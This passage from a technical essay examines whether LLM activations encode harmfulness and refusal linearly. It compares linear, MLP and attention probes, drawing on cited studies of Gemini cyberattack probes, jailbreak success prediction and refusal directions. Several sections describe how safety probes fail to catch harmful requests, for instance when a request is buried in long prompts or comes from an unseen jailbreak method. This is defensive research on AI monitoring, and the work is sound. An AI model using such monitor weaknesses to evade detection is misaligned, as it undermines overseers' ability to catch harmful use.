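$$\text{gap}_{\text{unfamiliar}}-\text{gap}_{\text{familiar}}=\text{loss}_{\text{linear}}-\text{loss}_{\text{nonlinear}},$$

where the gap is the nonlinear probe's lead and each loss is the drop from familiar to unfamiliar data. The gap therefore widens exactly when the linear probe loses more.

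Wang and colleagues tested this on Gemma 3 4B with an SVM, logistic regression and an MLP with 100 hidden units. All three scored 99.0% on familiar data but only about 23% to 30% on the harmless rewrites of harmful prompts. On the versions with a different style, the MLP scored 90.2% and the SVM, which the researchers count as a linear method, scored 82.7%. These restyled prompts were all harmless, so a probe could score higher by flagging fewer prompts. The MLP's higher score therefore doesn't show that it was better at distinguishing harmful from harmless prompts.

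Google's tests of probes for Gemini suggest that how a probe combines tokens can matter more than the shape of its decision boundary. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on activations from Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The training prompts were short, but the test set included long prompts. The harmful long prompts contained a harmful request buried among whole code repositories, and the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

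The standard linear probe scores every token and averages the scores. A mean-pooled MLP probe does the same with a nonlinear score,

$$s=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathrm{MLP}(x_j),$$

which differs from applying an MLP to one averaged activation, as Oldfield and colleagues did. It can respond to a nonlinear pattern at a single token, but averaging dilutes a short harmful passage just as it does for a linear probe. A 90-token request makes up only one part in 10,000 of a 900,000-token prompt.

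An attention probe passes each activation through an MLP and then takes a weighted average, with weights that depend on the activations. The "rolling" version computes this average over each ten-token window and uses the highest result. Another linear probe takes a moving average of its token scores and uses the highest value. These are the error rates, in per cent.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Jailbreaks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Harmless multi-turn chats flagged |
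|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average | 13.7 | 70.5 | 99.1 | 0.5 | 8.2 |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.4 | 3.0 | 1.7 | 13.6 | 75.4 |
| Attention | 10.0 | 2.4 | 87.9 | 0.0 | 3.3 |
| Attention, rolling | 8.6 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 11.5 |

The averaging linear probe missed far more jailbreaks than the attention probe, but comparing only these two would overstate the advantage of nonlinear probes. The other linear probe missed only 3% of the jailbreaks. Kramár and colleagues train both linear probes in the same way, so most of the averaging probe's misses came from averaging rather than from its linear boundary. However, the other linear probe had a high rate of false alarms, especially on harmless multi-turn chats about cybersecurity.

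On long attacks, the ordinary attention probe failed almost as badly as the averaging linear probe, despite having an MLP. The rolling version, which also has an MLP, missed only 3% and raised far fewer false alarms than the linear probe with a moving average. So nonlinearity may well help once the tokens are combined suitably, though the attention weights could also explain the difference. The paper reports that its new designs generalise better to long prompts than mean-pooled MLP probes, but its main table doesn't include such a probe. A direct test would combine linear and MLP token scores in the same way.

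Changing the activations can help both linear and nonlinear probes. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) added a short instruction after the user's message, telling the model to begin its response by classifying the input. They took the activations with this instruction included, then discarded it so that it didn't affect the actual reply. They tested on 13 benchmarks, holding each one out of the training data when testing on it.

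With a single-token linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B, adding a suffix that asked for "malicious" or "benign" raised the average AUROC by 3.8 points. Asking for the meaningless labels "A" or "B" raised it by 3.6, while an irrelevant sentence about the ocean had almost no effect. For probes that use many tokens, David and Fomin averaged the gains over five different suffixes. An MLP probe gained 1.5 points on Gemma, 0.9 on Qwen and 1.6 on Llama, and a probe that averages over tokens gained 2.1, 0.6 and 1.9. These figures compare each probe with itself, so they don't show which scored higher or lost more on unfamiliar data. The MLP probe still benefited from the added instruction, even though its boundary is nonlinear. The researchers don't claim that the improved probes detect actual harmfulness.

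The results from Oldfield and colleagues are also mixed. The MLP's lead over the linear probe shrank between the validation and test sets of WildGuardMix for the two base models, but the polynomial probe's lead was larger on ToxicChat than in any of the main comparisons. The effect of distribution shift evidently depends on what changes, so testing on one unfamiliar dataset can't show which kind of probe generalises better.

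The choice of settings can also favour one probe unfairly. If a researcher tunes both probes on a random validation set, the search favours settings that exploit quirks of the training datasets, and a flexible probe can exploit more of them. A fairer procedure holds out one dataset for testing and another for tuning, then rotates both. The researcher can then choose the regularisation that works best for each probe on unfamiliar prompts. With 18 datasets, there are 306 combinations of test and tuning datasets for every setting, which is still practical because the language model has to process each prompt only once.

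## Deciding whether a remaining gap shows nonlinear encoding

Suppose an MLP probe beats a linear probe by three points after a fair hyperparameter search, and keeps its lead on unfamiliar prompts. Suppose also that it clearly beats an equally flexible lexical baseline and is hardly better than the linear probe at memorising random verb labels. The lead then probably reflects how the model's activations are arranged. But it doesn't show that the model encodes harmfulness nonlinearly, because a linear probe can fail even when the model stores every relevant feature as a linear direction.

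### Two categories that no flat boundary can combine

Suppose activations have only two coordinates. Requests for help with fraud lie at $(2,-2)$, requests for help with weapons at $(-2,2)$, and harmless requests at $(0,0)$. The score $x_1-x_2-2$ is 2 for fraud and −2 for harmless requests, so a linear probe can separate those two groups. The score $x_2-x_1-2$ does the same for weapons. But no linear probe can separate both harmful categories from the harmless requests, because the harmless point lies halfway between them. For any weights and constant,

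$$s(0,0)=\tfrac12\big[s(2,-2)+s(-2,2)\big].$$

If both harmful points score above zero, the harmless point must too, so a linear probe gets at most two of the three points right.

A nonlinear probe can get all three right by flagging a request if either category's score is positive:

$$\max(x_1-x_2-2,\;x_2-x_1-2)=|x_1-x_2|-2 .$$

An MLP with two hidden units can compute this. The accuracy gap is 33 points even though the model stores each category linearly. Only the rule that pools the two categories into one label is nonlinear, and that rule may come from the annotators, as it did with the colours in the Othello case.

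The same three points fit two other explanations. They lie on one line, so they could be three values of a single variable that is harmful at both extremes. The harmful points are also farther from the origin, at a distance of 2.83, so a probe could separate them by vector length alone.

Quadratic probes are nearly sufficient on BeaverTails, but this doesn't help to choose between these explanations. The terms $(x_1-x_2)^2$ and $x_1^2+x_2^2$ and the product that solves an XOR pattern are all quadratic, so each explanation needs its own test.

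### Testing for pooled categories

If pooling causes the gap, the MLP should no longer outperform the linear probe when both are trained on one category of harm at a time. A researcher can also train one linear probe per category and flag a prompt if any of them classifies it as harmful. This combination should match the MLP on the pooled task, but it needs new thresholds because the probes' false positives accumulate. If each of 11 probes flags 1% of harmless prompts and their errors are independent, together they flag 10.5%.

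This test doesn't require category labels. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* fits several hyperplanes at once and flags an activation if it falls on the harmful side of any of them. The benign region is then a polytope, the flat-sided region on the benign side of every hyperplane. In the example with fraud and weapons, it is the strip between two parallel lines.

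The number of hyperplanes matters because many flat pieces can approximate a curve. In two dimensions, a square drawn around a circle has 27% more area than the circle, but a regular 16-sided polygon has only 1.3% more. If two or three hyperplanes close the gap, separate categories are a likely explanation. If the gap keeps narrowing as more hyperplanes are added, the boundary may be curved.

The same paper compared a single linear probe with a nonlinear polytope with 16 faces. Before any fine-tuning, the two distinguished harmful from benign activations about equally well, so there was hardly any gap to explain. However, the activations came from the models' responses, and the result may not hold for prompts.

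### How harm and refusal categories are arranged

Pooling several categories doesn't always defeat a linear probe. If fraud were at $(2,0)$ and weapons at $(0,2)$, the score $x_1+x_2-1$ would separate both from the harmless point. More generally, let $v_k$ be the average activation for category $k$ minus the average for harmless prompts. A flat boundary can separate all the category averages from the harmless average exactly when some direction $w$ satisfies

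$$w\cdot v_k>0\quad\text{for every }k .$$

No such direction exists if the $v_k$ can be summed to zero using nonnegative weights that are not all zero. In the original example, the two vectors cancel exactly.

Joad and colleagues published the numbers needed to check this for 11 kinds of refusal and non-compliance in Gemma 2 9B. These include hate speech, help with crime, requests that are too incomplete to answer, and requests for things the model can't do. Each direction is the difference between two averages, one over 32 prompts that call for non-compliance and one over 32 benign prompts. The cosine similarity between two directions is typically 0.4 to 0.6, and is highest between hate speech and help with crime, at 0.92. Only one of the 55 pairs has a negative cosine, at −0.06.

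Ten of the 11 directions use the same pool of benign prompts. The published cosines imply that the sum of these ten, after scaling them to equal length, has a cosine between 0.64 and 0.96 with each of them. A single linear probe along this sum can therefore place all ten category averages on the same side of the benign average.

The shared benign pool partly explains why the cosines are so high. Suppose the averages for two categories and for the benign prompts, $a_1$, $a_2$ and $b$, are equally long and at right angles to one another. The two categories then have nothing in common, but

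$$\cos(a_1-b,\;a_2-b)=\frac{\lVert b\rVert^2}{\sqrt2\,\lVert b\rVert\cdot\sqrt2\,\lVert b\rVert}=\frac12 .$$

Cosines of about 0.5 are therefore weak evidence that the categories share a refusal mechanism. A flat boundary can separate harmful from benign prompts only if the benign average doesn't lie between the harmful categories, and here it doesn't. Other harmless prompts might lie between them, such as questions about toxicology or crime fiction.

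Pooling can still cost a linear probe some accuracy when a flat boundary separates all the averages. Suppose $k$ category directions all have cosine $c$ with one another. The best single direction for all of them then has a cosine of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(k-1)c}{k}}$$

with each. For ten categories, this is 0.8 if $c=0.6$ and 0.32 if the directions are at right angles. A probe along that direction keeps only 80% or 32% of each category's distance from the harmless average. Individual prompts vary around the averages, so a shorter distance leads to more errors. An MLP could avoid some of them by treating the categories separately, which would give it a modest lead even though every category is linear.

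This may matter more for harmfulness than for refusal, because Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions were less aligned across categories than refusal directions. But the harmfulness directions still had positive cosines with each other on average, so they don't point in opposite directions as the ones in the example do.

Joad and colleagues also looked for shared features with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large learned set. For each category, they ranked 16,384 such features by how much more often they were active on refused harmful prompts than on benign prompts the model answered. In each of three layers, nearly 900 features were among the top 1,000 for all 11 categories. The researchers conclude that refusals share a core of features and differ in a smaller number of specialised ones. A shared core would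 make linear probing easier. However, the size of the overlap may be misleading because only a few features are active at any one token, so a list of 1,000 may include many that hardly differ between the two groups of prompts.

Shah and colleagues compared the weights of their 55 linear probes, each for a different kind of harm. They used singular value decomposition, which finds perpendicular directions and measures how much of the weights' total squared length lies along each. If $\sigma_i^2$ is the amount along direction $i$, in descending order, the effective rank is

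$$K=\min\Big\{m:\ \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sigma_i^2}{\sum_{i}\sigma_i^2}\ge 0.95\Big\}.$$

The 55 probes had an effective rank of 1 in every layer of Llama 3.1 8B except the second-to-last, so they lay almost along a single line in those layers.

This looks like strong evidence against the pooled-category explanation, but effective rank can't rule it out. The fraud and weapons probes, with weights $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$, also have an effective rank of 1, because squaring removes the sign. The signed cosines between the 55 probes would show whether they point the same way. They probably do, since every probe learned to separate harmful questions from ordinary Alpaca prompts. If so, their common direction may partly reflect the difference between those two collections. When the researchers flagged a prompt if any of the 55 probes fired, accuracy averaged only 0.65 on school maths problems and harmful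 requests from HarmBench.

The researchers then removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained new linear probes, which were still highly accurate. They suggest that each kind of harm may therefore have a nonlinear representation, but the result shows only that a second direction also separates the training categories. Jiang's repeated erasures had the same result for tasks unrelated to harm.

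Wollschläger and colleagues found "concept cones" of refusal directions. A cone contains every sum of a set of directions with weights that are zero or positive:

$$\{a_1v_1+\dots+a_kv_k:\ a_i\ge 0\}.$$

A linear probe can still work when refusal involves a multi-dimensional cone of this kind rather than a single direction. For example, in the cone spanned by $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, every point except the origin has a positive value of $x_1+x_2$. A linear probe fails if the cone contains two opposite directions, or if harmless prompts lie where no linear boundary can separate them from the harmful ones. The cones describe which directions affect refusal, so they don't by themselves show where harmful and harmless prompts lie.

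### A curved arrangement of one variable

The second explanation for the three points is a single variable that is harmful at both extremes. For example, instructions for giving someone a medicine could be dangerous if the dose is much too low or much too high. If the model encodes the dose linearly, along a straight line, a linear probe for harm still fails because harm isn't linear in the dose, with the safe doses lying between the dangerous ones.

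A curved encoding can make a linear probe's task easier. Suppose the model stores a dose $t$ at $(t,t^2)$, where $t=0$ is the correct dose. The dangerous doses −2 and 2 then lie at $(-2,4)$ and $(2,4)$, and the safe dose 0 lies at $(0,0)$. The score $x_2-2$ separates the dangerous doses from the safe one, and the linear probe succeeds because the encoding is curved. A near-tie between linear and nonlinear probes therefore doesn't prove that the encoding is linear either.

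Curvature can still cause a gap if the label changes often enough along the curve. A straight line cuts a circle at two points at most, so it can separate one unbroken harmful arc from the rest. If the circle has two harmful arcs with harmless arcs between them, no straight line can separate harmful from harmless.

To test for a curve, a researcher can write prompts that differ only in the variable of interest and average the activations at each value. Let $a$ and $b$ be the averages at two extremes and $m$ the average at a value in between. The distance from $m$ to the straight line through $a$ and $b$ is

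$$\big\lVert (m-a)-\big((m-a)\cdot u\big)u\big\rVert,\qquad u=\frac{b-a}{\lVert b-a\rVert}.$$

It is 4 for the curved doses and 0 for the straight ones. With real activations it is never exactly zero, because small random errors in thousands of coordinates add up. The researcher can compute the offset vector separately on each half of the prompts and take the dot product of the two vectors. If the offsets are only noise, this product should average about zero. The prompts should also use several wordings for each dose, since changing "5 mg" to "500 mg" changes the tokens as well as the dose.

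### Differences in vector length

A nonlinear probe can also gain an advantage if harmful prompts produce longer or shorter activation vectors. The reason may have little to do with harm. Suppose each token's activation is a common vector $c$ plus independent variation with an average squared length of $v$. The average over $T$ tokens then has an expected squared length of

$$\lVert c\rVert^2+\frac{v}{T}.$$

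With $\lVert c\rVert^2=25$ and $v=100$, this is 35 for a 10-token prompt and 26 for a 100-token prompt. If the harmful prompts in a dataset tend to be shorter than the harmless ones, a quadratic or MLP probe can use this difference, but a linear probe can use it only to the extent that length also affects the score along some direction. Oldfield and colleagues averaged over tokens in their main comparison, so prompt length could have contributed to the gaps they found.

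One simple test is to give the linear probe the squared length of the activation as an extra input. Another is to rescale every activation to the same length and retrain both probes. If either change removes most of the MLP's lead, length is a likely explanation, and the researcher should check whether the number of tokens accounts for it. The tests should use the original activations, because subtracting an average from a vector changes its length. In the fraud and weapons example, adding $(10,0)$ to all three points leaves the categories just as hard to separate with a flat boundary, but the harmless vector is no longer the shortest.

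Rescaling activations to unit length is a nonlinear step, so a linear probe on the rescaled activations has the boundary $w\cdot x+b\lVert x\rVert=0$, which is generally curved in the original space. The probe is a fair test of whether length matters, but it isn't a linear baseline for the original activations. Many current language models rescale the residual stream before each attention and MLP block, so those blocks don't receive the original length directly. A gap that depends on length alone would therefore be poor evidence that the model uses a nonlinear code for harm.

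### Tight clusters in t-SNE and UMAP plots

Hildebrandt and colleagues used low-dimensional maps of the activations, rather than probes, to conclude that refusal is nonlinear. One of their three mapping methods, principal component analysis (PCA), is linear and keeps the directions in which the points vary most. The other two, t-SNE and UMAP, are nonlinear and are designed to keep each point near its original neighbours.

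They scored each map by its generalized discrimination value (GDV). After rescaling the $D$ coordinates of the map to a standard deviation of ½, this is

$$\mathrm{GDV}=\frac{1}{\sqrt D}\big(\text{mean distance within classes}-\text{mean distance between classes}\big).$$

It is 0 for classes that overlap completely and about −1 for compact, well-separated ones. These are the best scores for each model and method, with the layer in brackets:

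| Model | PCA | t-SNE | UMAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.45 (12) | −0.62 (9) | −0.69 (16) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.51 (24) | −0.60 (11) | −0.80 (15) |
| Qwen2 0.5B | −0.46 (1) | −0.73 (5) | −0.87 (5) |
| Qwen2 1.5B | −0.44 (4) | −0.71 (2) | −0.89 (18) |
| Bloom 560M | −0.41 (5) | −0.60 (23) | −0.65 (22) |
| Bloom 3B | −0.40 (6) | −0.63 (28) | −0.66 (25) |

UMAP had the best GDV score for all six models and PCA the worst. The researchers take this as evidence that refusal has a nonlinear structure. But the GDV measures how compact the classes are in each projection, not whether a flat boundary can separate them in the full activation space.

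Perfect linear separation can produce a score as low as those for PCA. Suppose a two-dimensional map separates harmful from harmless prompts perfectly along its first coordinate, with each class at a single value, while the second coordinate is random noise that follows a bell curve. The average distance is then about 0.56 within classes and 1.20 between them, so

$$\mathrm{GDV}\approx\frac{0.56-1.20}{\sqrt2}\approx-0.45 .$$

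This is in the middle of the range for PCA. If another method drew the same prompts as two points, one for each class, that differed in both coordinates, the GDV would be −1. The improvement would come entirely from removing variation within each class that is unrelated to harm. Because t-SNE and UMAP preserve neighbourhoods rather than overall distances, they often produce compact groups, even from data that a flat boundary separates perfectly.

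PCA can also miss a linear boundary because it doesn't use the labels. If topic and length cause most of the variation, the first two components may capture those and omit a direction with less variance that separates the classes perfectly.

The maps also showed subclusters, for example among the harmful prompts at layer 11 of Qwen2 1.5B. These could be categories of harm, as in the pooled-category explanation, but several clusters can lie on the same side of a flat boundary. UMAP and t-SNE can also split continuous data into separate groups.

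Training logistic regression and an MLP on the full activations would directly test whether the gap shows nonlinear encoding. The linear probe would probably do very well, since AdvBench and Alpaca prompts are easy to tell apart. The results support the narrower claim that one-dimensional summaries omit some of the structure in the activations, but structure with several dimensions can still be linear.

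### Predicting which jailbreaks succeed

*What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* compared linear and nonlinear probes on a different task, predicting whether a jailbreak would succeed. The researchers applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests, which would give 10,500 attempts, but they report 10,800. They tested five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. An automated grader labeled an attempt successful if the model's reply fulfilled the harmful request.

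The researchers compared three probes of the activation at the prompt's last token, using equal numbers of successful and failed attempts. The probes were logistic regression, an MLP with eight hidden units and a small transformer. With activations averaged over all layers, accuracy was above 80% for both Llama models and Mistral, and at least 70% for Gemma and Qwen. The researchers describe the differences in accuracy between linear and nonlinear probes as "modest".

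Some of the test sets must have been small. For Llama 3.2 3B, the median attack succeeded 2% of the time and the best 14%, so there were at most about 820 successes in total. Balancing these with an equal number of failures and holding out a fifth of the data leaves at most about 330 test prompts, for which the standard error of an 80% accuracy is 2.2 points. The training set would have had at most about 1,300 prompts, fewer than the 3,072 coordinates of each activation, so the linear probe's test accuracy would depend heavily on regularisation.

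The random split put every attack method in both training and test data. Success rates differed greatly between methods, so a probe could do well by identifying the method and learning how often it succeeds. This could also favour a nonlinear probe. If each method forms its own cluster, and successful methods are scattered among unsuccessful ones, a curved boundary can separate the two groups even if each method has a linear representation. A useful baseline would predict success from the name of the attack method alone.

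The MLP's advantage was clearer when the researchers trained a probe on one layer and tested it on the others. The MLP exceeded 80% accuracy on more pairs of layers than the linear probe did. But a fixed cutoff can exaggerate a small difference. If a linear probe scored 79% on every pair and an MLP scored 81%, the MLP would pass the cutoff on every pair and the linear probe on none. Linear probes may also transfer poorly because activations shift or grow with depth, which makes the threshold learned on one layer wrong for another. Comparing AUROC would show whether the linear probe still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones.

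Neither kind of probe transferred well to new attack methods. The researchers took the ten most successful methods and held out each in turn. Average accuracy on the held-out method was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing, though accuracy was consistently higher for the Mistral model. The researchers conclude that different methods exploit "different, non-linear prompt features". The results support the claim that the features differ, but they provide little evidence that the features are nonlinear, because the MLP also failed on new methods and a linear feature specific to each attack would produce the same failure.

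Comparing the probes within each attack method would help distinguish these possibilities. If a linear probe matches the MLP for each method separately but not for all methods together, the gap comes from pooling them. If the MLP still outperforms the linear probe within a method, that would be better evidence for nonlinear encoding. Most methods succeeded too rarely for this comparison, so it would need many more attack attempts.

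### What causal evidence adds

The main evidence for nonlinear encoding in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* is that interventions guided by MLP probes changed the models' compliance more than interventions guided by linear probes. Interventions can provide causal evidence that probe accuracy alone can't. If a probe-guided change to an activation affects behaviour more than a random change of the same size, the model's later computations probably depend on something related to what the probe detects.

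However, the two interventions weren't equally optimised. For each direction of effect, the researchers tried five settings with the linear probe and 24 with the MLP. They chose settings that did little damage to the model's general knowledge, and the larger search gave them more chances to find one that also strongly affected compliance. They measured that effect on 100 requests, so a success rate near 50% has a standard error of 5 points. A fair comparison would use equally thorough searches and changes of the same size, and test the chosen settings on new requests.

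Even a fair comparison would test only one linear intervention. A linear probe is trained to separate two classes, not to change the model's behaviour, so if its effect is weak, another linear intervention could still have a stronger one.

A stronger causal effect from the MLP wouldn't prove nonlinear encoding either, because pooling categories can distort this comparison just as it can distort the accuracy comparison. In the fraud and weapons example, any fixed vector that moves fraud requests straight towards the harmless point moves weapons requests directly away from it. An intervention based on the nonlinear rule can move both towards the harmless point, so it would have a more consistent effect even though the model stores each category along a straight direction.

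Causal evidence also can't show how many separate mechanisms a model has. The 11 directions that Joad and colleagues compared had much the same effect on refusal, even though the angles between them differed. Wollschläger and colleagues found that directions at right angles don't necessarily act independently, because later layers are nonlinear and a change along one direction can alter the effect of another. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore define independence by what happens under intervention, not by the angle between directions.

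Interventions are more informative when two explanations predict different results. Suppose a model appears to store medicine doses along a curve. A researcher could replace the activation for one dose with either the point halfway along the curve to another dose or the midpoint of the straight line between them, then ask the model which dose the prompt mentions. If the model uses the curve, the point on the curve should produce an intermediate dose, while the point on the line should produce less consistent answers. If the encoding is linear and the curve comes from unrelated variation, both points should work about equally well. Even if the model uses a curve for dose, it may not use one for harm.
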